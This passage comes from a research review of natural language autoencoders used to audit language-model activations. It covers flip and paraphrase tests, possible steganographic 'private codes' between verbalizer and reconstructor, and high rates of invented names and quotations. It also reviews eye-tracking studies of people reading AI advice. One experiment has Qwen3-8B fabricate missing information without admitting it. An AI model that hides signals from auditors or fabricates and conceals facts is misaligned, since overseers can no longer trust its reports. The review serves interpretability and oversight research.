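Dingeto tried to fix this by training the Qwen verbalizer with a direct reward for writing score-dependent clauses. The reward went up, but the separate audit of individual claims found no real improvement, with 4.2 to 4.6 per cent passing at the lowest threshold. The verbalizer had learned to merge and repackage sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

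A simpler version of the test needs less computation. It covers the words of the claim with neutral filler, instead of asking a language model for a false alternative, and computes the score again. It agreed almost perfectly with the flip test about which claims were score-dependent (an AUC of 0.997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It takes one more run of the reconstructor per claim, so an auditor could use it while reading.

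### Rewriting the text without changing its meaning

The reconstructor might not read an explanation as a person would, although we have assumed so far that it roughly does. Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could come to use word order or a choice between synonyms as a hidden signal, a practice known as steganography. An auditor who read the explanation for its ordinary meaning would then miss the signal.

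Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether explanations carried information in their exact wording by changing the wording while keeping the meaning. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the loss didn't grow over training. If the information had been in the exact wording, translation should have destroyed most of it.

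Two other rewrites lowered FVE substantially. One compressed the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other made it more coherent by removing contradictory claims. The researchers point out that both remove information, so the losses aren't clear evidence of a hidden signal. Still, removing contradictions made reconstruction worse, even though at least one of any two contradictory claims must be false. Some of the false claims may have been useful to the reconstructor, or the rewriting may have removed other useful material along with them.

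Dingeto ran similar tests on the Qwen NLA, with harsher changes as well:

| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Cover function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 |
| Cover content words such as nouns and verbs | 0.04 |

Removing an explanation's content words makes it almost useless to the reconstructor, but most rewordings lower the score relatively little. We would expect this if the score mainly reflects the gist of the input.

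Denamganaï expected to find a private dialect in the Qwen NLA and recorded this prediction before running the test. An outside model reworded the explanations of 60 conversations. Denamganaï measured how far each rewording turned the reconstructed vector, as a fraction of how far an explanation of some other activation would have turned it. The fraction was 0.021 for the typical rewording and 0.152 for shuffled words. The prediction was mostly wrong, although word order clearly affects the reconstruction.

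Some signs of a dialect remained. When the same amount of wording was changed, the outside paraphrases did slightly more damage than substitutions the verbalizer had ranked highly. The difference was 0.073 (p = 0.041), so the evidence for it is weak. A more practical concern is that 5 per cent of the rewordings did more than a quarter as much damage as a wrong explanation, even though a judge model had accepted them as equivalent. Denamganaï adds that a person reading the text couldn't tell which rewordings these were.

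Rewrite tests can detect a signal in an explanation's wording but may miss one in its meaning. If an NLA swapped "reward" and "penalty", as in Denamganaï's proof, a paraphrase or a French translation might preserve the swapped meaning, and the false explanation would pass the test.

### Private codes and the independent reconstructor

The private codes in Dingeto's artificial system were of this kind. The correct description of every activation in that system is known, because its small language models read only stories made from templates. Each story fills five slots: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation is taken after the first three slots and before the last two. It can't contain the activity or the ending, because the model hasn't read them yet and the template fills them at random.

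In one of these stories, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The NLA's explanation puts her at a market with a mirror, and then has her paint and find a shell. Its score is 0.94. Flipping each word gives the following:

| Word in the explanation | True? | Drop in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| market | No | 0.10 |
| mirror | No | 0.11 |
| paint | No | 0.14 |
| shell | No | 0.00 |

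The score depends on three false words, "market", "mirror" and "paint", and hardly at all on the only true one. "Paint" matters most, although it describes an event that the activation can't contain, so the reconstructor must be using the word for something other than the fact that somebody in the story paints. An auditor who used the flip test to decide which words to believe would choose the three false ones.

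Dingeto doesn't use "private code" to imply an intent to deceive. Across the five training runs, the share of claims in the affected slots that were score-dependent was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

Spotting a code this way requires knowing the truth. A second, independent reconstructor gives more direct evidence that the convention is private, because it was trained to turn text into activations with none of the verbalizer's output and so cannot pick up the pair's conventions. When Dingeto repeated the flip test with it, the share of score-dependent claims in the coded slots fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True claims that had been score-dependent mostly remained so. A worse reconstructor should have lost those too, so lower quality alone cannot explain the drop. Another independent reconstructor, trained on differently worded sentences, gave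 nearly the same results.

It's less clear how far this applies to the NLAs that people use. An explanation in the artificial setting has only five words that vary, so the verbalizer may have to reuse the false ones for lack of space. A real NLA can write several hundred tokens. But an NLA that Dingeto trained for Pythia-160M showed a similar pattern on ordinary text. Of the words its explanations said were in the passage, 48 per cent were score-dependent at the lowest threshold, and only 6 per cent actually appeared in the passage.

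Denamganaï also ran the ranking test on slightly altered accounts with the reconstructors swapped, giving Qwen's explanations to Gemma's reconstructor and vice versa. Each reconstructor ranked the accounts by how close their vectors were to the explanation's vector. Qwen's reconstructor did no better than Gemma's on Qwen's explanations. On Gemma's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor did better than Qwen's by 12 percentage points, but it did worse by 18 points when a paraphrase replaced the true account, which Denamganaï could not explain. Gemma's NLA may therefore have some private conventions, while this test found none in Qwen's.

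Audrey Anurin tried a similar exchange, measured by the reconstruction score. According to Denamganaï's summary, one model's reconstructor could still use explanations from another model's verbalizer, but the swap lost the equivalent of 20 to 60 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning. Private codes could explain the loss, but so could harmless differences in style between the two NLAs, so the loss alone doesn't show that any of the wording was false.

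### When two claims carry the same fact

Redundancy is a problem for every test that changes one thing at a time, and NLA explanations are very repetitive. In the explanation of the rhyming couplet, deleting a single mention of "rabbit" would probably have little effect because so many others would remain. Redundancy could also partly explain why deleting Gemma's opening paragraphs did so little harm, if the last paragraph repeats some of their content.

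An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose an NLA explains an activation from someone's message to a chatbot. Two of its claims are that the writer is a nurse and that the writer has just finished a night shift on a hospital ward. Either one is enough to tell the reconstructor that the writer works in a hospital. The squared errors, also invented, might look like this:

| Text given to the reconstructor | Squared error |
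|---|---|
| Full explanation | 0.30 |
| Without the claim about the nurse | 0.30 |
| Without the claim about the night shift | 0.31 |
| Without either claim | 0.46 |

Deleting one claim at a time would suggest that the score doesn't depend on where the writer works, even though it depends heavily on that fact. The flip test could mislead in the same way. If "nurse" became "teacher", the mention of the hospital ward would still indicate the workplace to the reconstructor. Deleting claims in pairs would reveal the dependence here, but an explanation with ten claims has 45 pairs, and a fact that appears in three places would remain after any two were deleted. Testing every combination of ten claims would take 1,023 runs of the reconstructor for a single activation. Grouping the claims that express the same fact and deleting each group as a whole would be more practical, though someone would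 have to decide which claims belong together.

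## How often the claims in an explanation are true

Most of the specific claims that NLA explanations make about the input text are false. Researchers can check this by splitting an explanation into claims and comparing each one with the text, which doesn't require understanding the activation. Claims about the general subject are true much more often than claims about names, numbers and quotations, so an explanation can be useful even when most of its claims are wrong.

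### Themes, names and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 sort the claims by how specific they were. The input supported about 64 per cent of the broadest claims, which were about themes (for example, that a passage concerned historical records of the Joseon dynasty). It supported about 28 per cent of the claims that named an entity, such as a Korean king, and about 24 per cent of the most specific claims, which gave details such as a supposed quotation. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text.

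Bazzani and Mossing compared explanations from an NLA for Qwen3-8B with the source documents and found that the explanations reproduced only 2.8 consecutive tokens on average, so a full sentence in quotation marks is unlikely to be in the document word for word. Readers should trust names and quotations least until someone has searched the transcript for them, even though such details make an explanation look well founded.

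The errors may arise partly because the activation doesn't contain the details. Dingeto trained simple linear classifiers to recover information about the input from single activations of Qwen2.5-7B. After correction for chance, their accuracy was about 6 per cent for specific facts and 18 per cent for the gist. Dingeto also took 316 false claims whose correct value was a single token, and applied the model's own output step to the activation to rank the possible tokens. At the layer the NLA reads, the correct value was among the top 50 tokens in only 0.6 per cent of cases. At a layer near the end of the model the figure was 10.1 per cent, so reading a later layer would recover some of the missing details but not most.

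The verbalizer writes names and quotations anyway, presumably because the summaries it learned from contained many of them. Sampling more explanations doesn't help much. When Dingeto had a judge model pick the most truthful of five explanations, the share of false claims fell only from 74.7 to 68.8 per cent.

Repetition is a better guide to whether a claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim in the final token's explanation also appeared in the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true, and the researchers give them more weight in audits. However, the ten explanations are not independent. The activations hold much of the same information and the same verbalizer describes them all, so a mistaken association could also recur. Some of the effect may also arise because themes last longer in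 a text than details do, and claims about themes are more often true.

### Useful text that is mostly false

Lek and colleagues measured usefulness and truth separately. They gave one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three different jobs and restricted what it could see in each:

- The usefulness judge sees only the explanation and answers multiple-choice questions. Twelve sets of questions ask about properties of the input, such as its topic, sentiment, tense or language. Others ask which of ten continuations is the real one, or whether the model went on to answer, refuse or ask for clarification.
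- The source-support judge sees the explanation and the input. It splits the explanation into claims and labels each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and it has to quote the input as evidence for the first two labels.
- The writing judge sees only the explanation and counts unclear wording, self-contradictions and needless repetition.

In one example, the input gives Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of a man whose stage name is Jonn Hart. The explanation from the Qwen NLA gives the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The source-support judge marked the names as contradicted, and the writing judge marked them as inconsistent with each other. But the explanation is right that the passage is revealing somebody's real name, and two of the invented surnames end much like the true one.

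The four NLAs that Anthropic's researchers released for open models all combined useful answers with mostly unsupported claims:

| Model that the NLA describes | Classification questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the text in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
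| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

The judge also picked the right continuation from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time for every model, but a rough idea of the topic and the last few words might be enough to rule out the nine wrong ones. The classification questions had between two and fourteen possible answers, so some were easy to guess.

A passage from Bazzani and Mossing's tests shows how wrong claims can lead to right answers. The passage announces an event run by a Korean language programme, apparently at Cornell, since the prize is a Cornell gift card. It breaks off at "raise awareness of". The NLA's explanation mentions a student organization at UC Berkeley, a Korean club at Loyola Chicago, cultural lunches and students from China. Most of these details are wrong, but each wrong detail belongs to the right category. From the explanation, a reader could still tell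 what the passage was about, that it was promotional, that it concerned a university and that the next words would probably be about Korean language or culture.

The reconstructor can use wrong details in the same way. A 2026 forum post, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, reports that about 90 per cent of the names, numbers and quotations from an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B had no support in the input. Replacing them with others of the same kind, such as Austin for Redmond, lowered FVE by 0.219 on average. Rewriting the topics and styles while keeping the names lowered it by only 0.072. This seems to conflict with Dingeto's finding that changing a single detail rarely affects the score, but the experiment changed all the names in an explanation together, so redundancy among them could explain the difference. The result also comes from one person's experiment on one model.

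Explanations that contain errors can still reveal things that the model fails to report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book. They gave it either the text or NLA explanations of several activations from that text. It did better with the explanations for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either input, so the explanations mainly made up for a weakness of the smaller model.

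All these questions are fairly coarse. In Denamganaï's ranking test, explanations helped little in telling a true account from a slightly altered one. An auditor can therefore learn from an explanation that a transcript involves, say, a refund dispute, but shouldn't rely on it for who asked for the refund or how much money was at stake.

### NLAs trained on false summaries

An NLA first learns to imitate summaries by Claude, so its errors might come from Claude's guesses. In one experiment, researchers appended a demand for the destruction of Carthage to those summaries. They ran two more experiments on Qwen2.5-7B to find out how much Claude's guesses matter.

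In the milder test, the researchers told Claude to work a love of Carthage into every summary, so that it would be harder to remove than a fixed closing sentence. For example, Claude compared the momentum of an unfinished list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, 9 per cent of the NLA's explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps only 0.6 per cent did. At the end, 1,000 explanations contained two mentions, neither of them affectionate and one of them a reference to Carthage College. Reconstruction training thus removes at least some of the slant in the summaries, probably because the verbalizer has a limited number of tokens and metaphors about Carthage waste them.

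The other is the experiment with false summaries. Claude had to identify the features a model would use to predict the next words, then write related nonsense instead. For an advertisement for a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. Not everything it wrote was false, and it nearly always quoted the last words of the snippet correctly.

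The researchers trained one NLA on these summaries and another on normal ones, keeping all other settings the same. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims in explanations of 1,000 new texts. The judge gave partial credit to partly true claims and skipped those it couldn't assess.

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after imitation | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
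| True claims after imitation | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The false summaries greatly lowered FVE at first, but reinforcement learning removed nearly all of the difference without making the explanations much more truthful. The final scores were 0.70 and 0.68, and an auditor who knew only those scores would have no reason to suspect that one NLA made true claims about ten times as often as the other. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than both, 0.61, but a far higher share of true claims.

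Almost entirely false text can reconstruct an activation well, perhaps because its few true parts, especially the correct quotation of the final words, provide most of the information needed. In a side experiment, the researchers trained an NLA on summaries cut down to their last paragraph, the one about the final token, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. The falsehoods may also be systematic. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese fishing villages when a text is about Latin American textiles, the reconstructor can learn to treat the villages as a sign of textiles. Both accounts could be true, but the side experiment supports the first more directly.

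The researchers used only 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as the standard recipe, and a small, fairly old model. A larger model might respond differently to false summaries. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that whether an NLA's claims are true depends heavily on the summaries it starts from, and that reconstruction training can't be relied on to correct them.

### Does training make the claims less accurate?

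In the NLA trained on normal summaries, the share of true claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during reinforcement learning. Lek and colleagues also found that confabulation increased by up to 11 percentage points when they trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their NLAs for Claude models, and took this as a sign that reinforcement learning probably doesn't reward confabulation directly.

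Bazzani and Mossing found improvement on every evaluation, including the accuracy of claims about the text, in the first 100 of 500 steps. They single out later declines in identifying the period of a book and the technique behind a maths answer, but not in the accuracy of claims.

Lek and colleagues also report correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 between FVE and an index of confabulation. These are weaker evidence than they look, because the index averages the share of unsupported claims with the number of writing defects, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that the writing gets worse. Any two quantities that rise steadily over a training run will also be correlated, whether or not one causes the other. Flow-NLA uses a different reward, and its share of unsupported claims stayed near or below the starting level, which is better evidence that the reward matters.

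The studies differ in many ways, so they may not conflict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worked with much more capable models. The source-support judge counts a claim against an explanation if the input neither supports nor contradicts it, while Bazzani and Mossing leave out claims that their judge can't check. The mix of claims could matter too. Suppose that claims about themes and claims about details are each true as often as they are for the Opus 4.6 NLA. If early explanations had equal numbers of each, about 44 per cent of their claims would be true. If later explanations had four details for every theme, this would fall to 32 per cent, even though the NLA had become no worse at either kind of claim. It is only a guess that training shifts the mix in this way.

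For small open models, false claims probably increase over a long training run, since two groups found this independently. The only result for Claude models shows no change. Further training for reconstruction does not seem to reduce false claims in either case.

Rewarding truth directly works better. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 steps at the end of training in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. The claims became substantially more accurate, and little else got worse, except that the NLA became less sensitive to concepts injected into the model. When they used the same kind of reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. The explanation for the Korean event mentioned a "likely university setting" instead of naming Berkeley or Loyola. This is more accurate, but an auditor would learn less from it than from a correct name.

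The forum post reports on a simpler reward, given for naming things that a text search could find in the input. Over 800 steps, the share of named items found in the input rose from 12.4 to 41.7 per cent, while FVE barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.419. Reconstruction evidently doesn't require the names to be wrong. But a text search doesn't check whether the explanation describes the named person or thing correctly.

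### Claims about what the model is thinking

Language models did nearly all of the judging, and the results depend on the judge and the method. For the released Qwen NLA, Dingeto's test gave a false-claim rate of about 75 per cent and the source-support judge gave 93 per cent. The texts and the definitions of a claim differed, so both figures could be right, but a precise percentage for any of these NLAs probably means little outside its own study. Most of the figures are also for models much smaller than those companies audit before release, with the Opus 4.6 NLA the main exception.

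A claim can also be unsupported by the input but still informative about the activation. The statement that the couplet's final token was "rabbit" may be an example. Source-support rates may therefore somewhat understate how well NLAs describe activations.

None of these truth rates cover claims about what the model is thinking, which is the larger gap. Lek and colleagues exclude claims about hidden computation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit their results to claims about the input. Bazzani and Mossing train with a reward for truth, but they tell the judge that claims about the model's inner state "earn nothing and cost nothing". This reward could therefore make an NLA much more accurate about the input without improving its claims about the model at all.

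Denamganaï quotes an evaluation that found a directly contradicted claim in nearly every NLA explanation, and whose evaluators therefore have little confidence in the claims they can't check. Their doubt seems like a sensible starting point, since the same verbalizer writes both kinds of claim and its training doesn't reward truth in either. However, a claim that the model suspects it is being tested is broad, more like a theme than a name, and the Opus 4.6 NLA was right about most themes. This is only mildly reassuring, since an NLA may do well on themes because activations hold a lot of information about the subject of a text, and they may hold much less about what the model makes of it.

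Bazzani and Mossing ran the closest thing to a direct check. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where the model reliably made up the missing information without admitting it. Some explanations of activations from the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records", which a judge model counted as signs of fabrication. Only about 1 per cent of explanations from transcripts without any fabrication contained such signs, so they are rarely false alarms, at least in this setting. But that phrase could also mean that the model represents the text as resembling a template or a worked example, rather than that it knows it is deceiving someone.

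## Eye-tracking studies of people reading AI explanations

Nobody appears to have recorded where people look when they read explanations of a model's internals or the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Researchers have, however, tracked the gaze of people reading AI advice. In the study closest to an auditor's work, physicians looked much more at dangerous advice than at safe advice, but they did not look clearly more at the explanations beside dangerous advice than at those beside safe advice.

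### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker films a reader's pupils, and its software estimates which point on the page or screen the reader is looking at. As Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) explain in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, the eyes move through text in jumps called saccades, separated by pauses called fixations, and the reader takes in information only during the fixations. A fixation typically lasts about a quarter of a second.

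Researchers outline parts of the display as regions of interest, then count the fixations in each region or add up the time the gaze rests there, called dwell time. With precise equipment they can also measure single words. Go-past time, for example, is the time from when a reader first looks at a word until they move on to the right of it, including any backtracking. In the explanation of the rhyming couplet, a researcher could compare dwell time on the sentence about the white jacket with dwell time on the mentions of "rabbit".

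These numbers are interesting mainly because people tend to think about what they are looking at. Theories of reading assume "a relatively tight link between the eye and the mind", according to *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*, a guide for researchers, but that assumption is about normal reading. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* cites an estimate that minds wander during roughly 20 to 40 per cent of reading time. The eyes keep moving over the text while the reader thinks about something else.

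Mind wandering also makes eye-tracking data harder to interpret. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, a review, links it to fewer and longer fixations and more blinking. Researchers often take a long fixation as a sign of effort, but it could also come from a reader who has stopped following the text. Attentive readers normally respond to features of the words, such as how rare they are, and wandering readers should respond less, so word-level data can help tell the two apart in a way that total dwell time for a whole region can't.

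An attentive reader may look at a sentence for a long time because it is difficult, interesting or suspicious. *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (2026), a survey of datasets, points out that people differ a great deal in how they move their eyes. A dwell time of two seconds therefore means little until a researcher compares it with the same person's dwell time elsewhere.

### Physicians with safe and unsafe advice

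*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the gaze of 19 intensive-care physicians in a hospital's simulation suite. Each physician wore eye-tracking glasses and saw six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The room had a mannequin, a working vital signs monitor and a paper chart, and one of the experimenters played a nurse.

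The physicians examined each patient and prescribed the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed an AI system's recommended doses with four explanations, and the physicians confirmed or changed their prescription. The AI system was fictional, and the researchers had written its advice. The advice was safe for four of the patients and unsafe for the other two, for whom it recommended far too much or far too little of a treatment.

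One explanation described in words how much better the system rated its recommended action than the alternatives. Another gave the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death. A third ranked the five pieces of patient data that had contributed most to the advice, and the last showed the three past cases that had most influenced the system in training. The researchers rotated the explanations' positions on the screen between patients so that none was always in the best corner.

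A common argument for explanations is that they help users catch bad advice. A user who doubts a recommendation can read the reasons, find the flaw and reject it. If physicians used explanations this way, they should have looked at them more when the advice was unsafe.

| Average number of fixations | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| On the whole AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| On the explanations | 75 | 94 |

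The difference for the whole screen was statistically significant, and the researchers attribute it almost entirely to the recommendation itself. The explanations received about a quarter more fixations when the advice was unsafe, but this difference was not significant, and Nagendran and colleagues calculated afterwards that their sample was too small to detect a difference reliably. The result therefore doesn't establish whether physicians turned to the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

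The explanations for a given patient were also identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The researchers did this to keep the experiment small, and they list it as a limitation. The experiment therefore can't show whether physicians would have looked longer at an explanation with a visible error, which is the case an auditor would care about most.

After the session, the physicians rated how useful they had found the explanations. The average rating was 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the ratings did not correlate with the number of fixations for any of the four types of explanation. The past cases had by far the lowest rating, 1.4, but physicians looked at them about six times as much as chance would predict from the space they took up. This was the highest ratio of the four types. The ranked list of patient data had the lowest ratio, 3.3. The physicians may have spent longer on the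 past cases because these contained more text, whereas the list was mostly graphical.

Two other results make the fixation counts harder to interpret. The physicians blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI screen and its explanations as when looking at the patient, monitor and chart (23.7 blinks a minute compared with 12.0). People usually blink less when they concentrate, so the physicians may not have been concentrating hard during the extra looks at the screen. The number of fixations was also not strongly related to how far a physician moved the dose towards the AI system's recommendation. In an earlier study using a spatial reasoning task, however, Cao and Huang (2022) found that people who looked more at the AI advice agreed with it more. If looking more goes with agreement in one task but not in another, it can't serve as a general measure of belief.

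*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports on all 38 physicians who took part in the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The glasses produced usable data for only half of the participants. The researchers saw no sign that this biased the sample, but senior physicians made up 32 per cent of those with gaze data and 55 per cent of the whole group.

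Most of the 38 physicians would have stopped the unsafe advice, but those with gaze data did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues see no outward sign that the physicians wanted to "debug" the recommendation. This may be less worrying than it sounds, because the physicians had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, and the unsafe recommendations were deliberately extreme, so many probably recognized the error as soon as they saw the number.

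### Do explanations draw readers away from the evidence?

Reading an explanation may leave less time for looking at the thing it explains. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) compared versions of a tool that gives advice on shift plans, with and without explanations. The researchers outlined three regions: the advice and any explanations, a list of rule violations, and the shift plan itself.

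When people saw explanations, a larger share of their gaze went to the advice region and a smaller share to the shift plan, but the total time in each region did not reliably change. Some of this difference is unsurprising because the advice region had more text. The researchers suggest that the explanations "reduced the need for manual visual verification" of the plan. But gaze data can show, at most, that people verified the plan less. Whether they needed to verify it less depends on whether the advice and explanations were right.

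In *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 54 participants, most aged 18 to 24, judge twelve factual claims as true or false in a laboratory. Each claim came with supporting evidence on the same screen. Four claims had no AI advice, four had correct advice, and four had incorrect advice similar in length and style to the correct advice.

| | No advice | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
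|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the decision (1–7) | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 77% | 82% |

Advice made people more confident whether it was correct or not, but did not make their decisions significantly more or less accurate. They fixated on the claim and evidence fewer times when they had correct advice than when they had none. They looked at the claim and evidence more when the advice was incorrect than when it was correct, and took longest to move on to the rating questions. They seem to have been checking the advice, and their answers to a separate question confirmed that they generally noticed which advice was wrong.

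People returned to the evidence after bad advice in the fact-checking task but apparently not in the intensive-care simulation. This may be because the physicians saw the advice only after they had finished with the evidence, while the fact-checkers could compare the two line by line. The unsafe doses may also have been easier to reject on sight than a well-written false answer. If so, readers go back to the source when it is on the same screen and the error isn't obvious. This is a guess from two very different experiments, but an auditor's display could easily put the transcript next to the explanation.

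Sun and colleagues also trained models to predict from gaze data whether a person's decision was correct. Most were about 79 per cent accurate, which the researchers describe as relatively reliable. However, participants were right about 79 per cent of the time, so always predicting a correct decision would have done equally well. That strategy would have an AUC of 0.5, which is chance, and the models' AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.62 when they used gaze data from all the trials. Models predicting whether a person felt confident did a little better, at 0.59 to 0.67. The relationship between gaze and these outcomes also changed with the type of advice, so a model that worked for correct advice didn't necessarily work for incorrect advice. These results suggest that gaze data would be a poor way to detect that an auditor has accepted a false claim.

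Asking people what they relied on gives a different kind of evidence. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, had 288 online participants accept or reject eight loan applications each. Some worked alone, some saw an AI prediction with its confidence and the system's general accuracy, and the rest also saw one of four kinds of explanation:

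- similar past applications
- how much each detail of the application had contributed to the prediction
- a rule that covered the case
- changes to the application that would have reversed the prediction

The 192 participants who received explanations ranked the details of the application as most important to their decisions, the explanation second, and the prediction with its confidence and accuracy last. People with a high need for cognition, the personality trait of enjoying effortful thought, gave the same ranking as those without it. Cau and Spano had expected only the group without it to rank the explanation last.

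This seems to contradict the intensive-care results, where the recommendation attracted the extra attention. But Cau and Spano did not track anyone's eyes, and the physicians' ratings of the explanations were unrelated to where they had looked. People may sincerely report that an explanation mattered even if they barely glanced at it. The ranking also does not support the idea that auditors, who presumably enjoy effortful thought more than most people, will weigh explanations differently.

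### Position on the page

NLA explanations are several paragraphs long, so it matters whether readers pay as much attention to the end as to the beginning. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) tested how position affects attention on search pages. Their 36 participants completed ten search tasks on imitation Google pages, with an AI-written summary above ten ordinary links.

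On average, participants spent 27.3 seconds looking at the summary and 14.8 seconds at the links, although the links had 2.8 times as many words. They spent about 170 milliseconds per word on the summary, 100 on the first link, 70 on the second, 55 on the third, and between about 36 and 54 on each of the rest. Participants spent four times as long looking at the part of the page that was visible without scrolling as at everything below it. Individual fixations lasted equally long in both parts, so the difference came from participants making fewer fixations in the lower part.

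The summary was always at the top, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its position from that of its content. Allawati and colleagues speculate that interest played a part, citing an older study in which the first search result received the most attention even though advertisements stood above it. The decline in attention from the first link to the third resembles what earlier studies of search pages found. Position is a likely cause, though search engines also try to put better links higher.

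Participants did not place more trust in what they looked at more. Of the 33 who answered a question about trustworthiness, 15 trusted the ordinary results more and 12 trusted the AI summary more. Eight mentioned needing to check the summaries. The researchers had removed the source links that Google normally includes in its summaries because the links complicated the eye tracking, so participants who wanted to check a statement had to look for it among the results below.

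### People reading free text from chatbots

A chatbot's answer is the closest match in form to an NLA explanation, since both are free text from a language model. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 59 online workers through their webcams. The workers chose topics they wanted to learn about, asked a chatbot at least three questions on each, and either rated single answers or compared two answers side by side.

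On average, readers paid most attention to the early part of an answer. They reached the end of short answers quickly and then reread them, but they moved through long answers more slowly and spent more of their time near the beginning. When two answers appeared side by side, readers concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer. In the left-hand answer, they looked mostly near the end of the first line and the start of the next few.

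Workers' reading habits varied widely around these averages. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and turned back, and some hardly read the answer at all. The share who hardly read is probably higher than in the data, because Chang and colleagues had already removed 24 of their original 83 workers, using filters that included how much of the text a person had looked at.

The researchers then tried to predict which of two answers a worker preferred. Models that used only the text were right about 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Adding gaze and mouse movements raised this to 64 per cent. The mouse data contributed more overall, partly because people have to scroll through long answers with the mouse. Gaze was more useful for short ones.

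Lopez-Cardona and colleagues collected more precise data in a laboratory. Their 24 participants, all with at least a master's degree, read pairs of chatbot answers, rated each answer and chose the one they preferred. Reading patterns differed between the preferred and rejected answers. But choosing a preferred answer is different from judging whether it is true. Participants could also skip up to a third of the prompts if they felt they didn't know enough about the subject, whereas an auditor can't skip a claim that a model is "planning" something.

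### Readers who barely read

Reading time is a cruder measure than gaze but much easier to collect from large groups. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 283 online participants who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants looked at a table of data, made a first choice, saw an AI suggestion and made a final choice.

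As an attention check, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI suggestion. Of those who saw it, 87 per cent did not follow it. In 44.8 per cent of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

The 87 per cent figure probably exaggerates how little people read. The instruction was in the easiest of the 15 cases, and everyone who saw it had already made the correct choice and then found that the AI system agreed, so they had little reason to read further. Some may also have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. Spillner and colleagues concluded that the instruction was a poor test of whether people took the task seriously, though it did show that most didn't read every explanation in detail.

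When the AI suggestion matched participants' first choice, they spent about 46 per cent less time before the final choice. Most participants also saw an explanation of which data had influenced the prediction, as coloured highlighting in the table, a bar chart or written text. Compared with no explanation, the highlighting roughly doubled the time, the bar chart tripled it and the text quadrupled it. Text takes longer to read than colours, so the extra time doesn't mean that people thought harder about the explanation.

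Final choices made in under two seconds were correct 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.8 per cent for those that took more than twenty seconds, though people may have spent longer on harder cases. Glancing at the suggestion may be sensible for a simple prediction about a student, but an auditor who glances at an NLA explanation will probably pick up its theme and miss the invented names.

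### What carries over to auditors

Some of these findings probably apply to auditors better than others.

The physicians match auditors best in expertise, but their extra attention to unsafe advice depended on recognizing that it was unsafe. They knew roughly what dose a patient needed before the AI system recommended one. An auditor can similarly check claims about the input against the input itself, but has no such standard for claims about the model's internal state. Even a false claim about the input usually fits the text's subject, so it looks much less odd than an extreme overdose and may not attract an expert's gaze.

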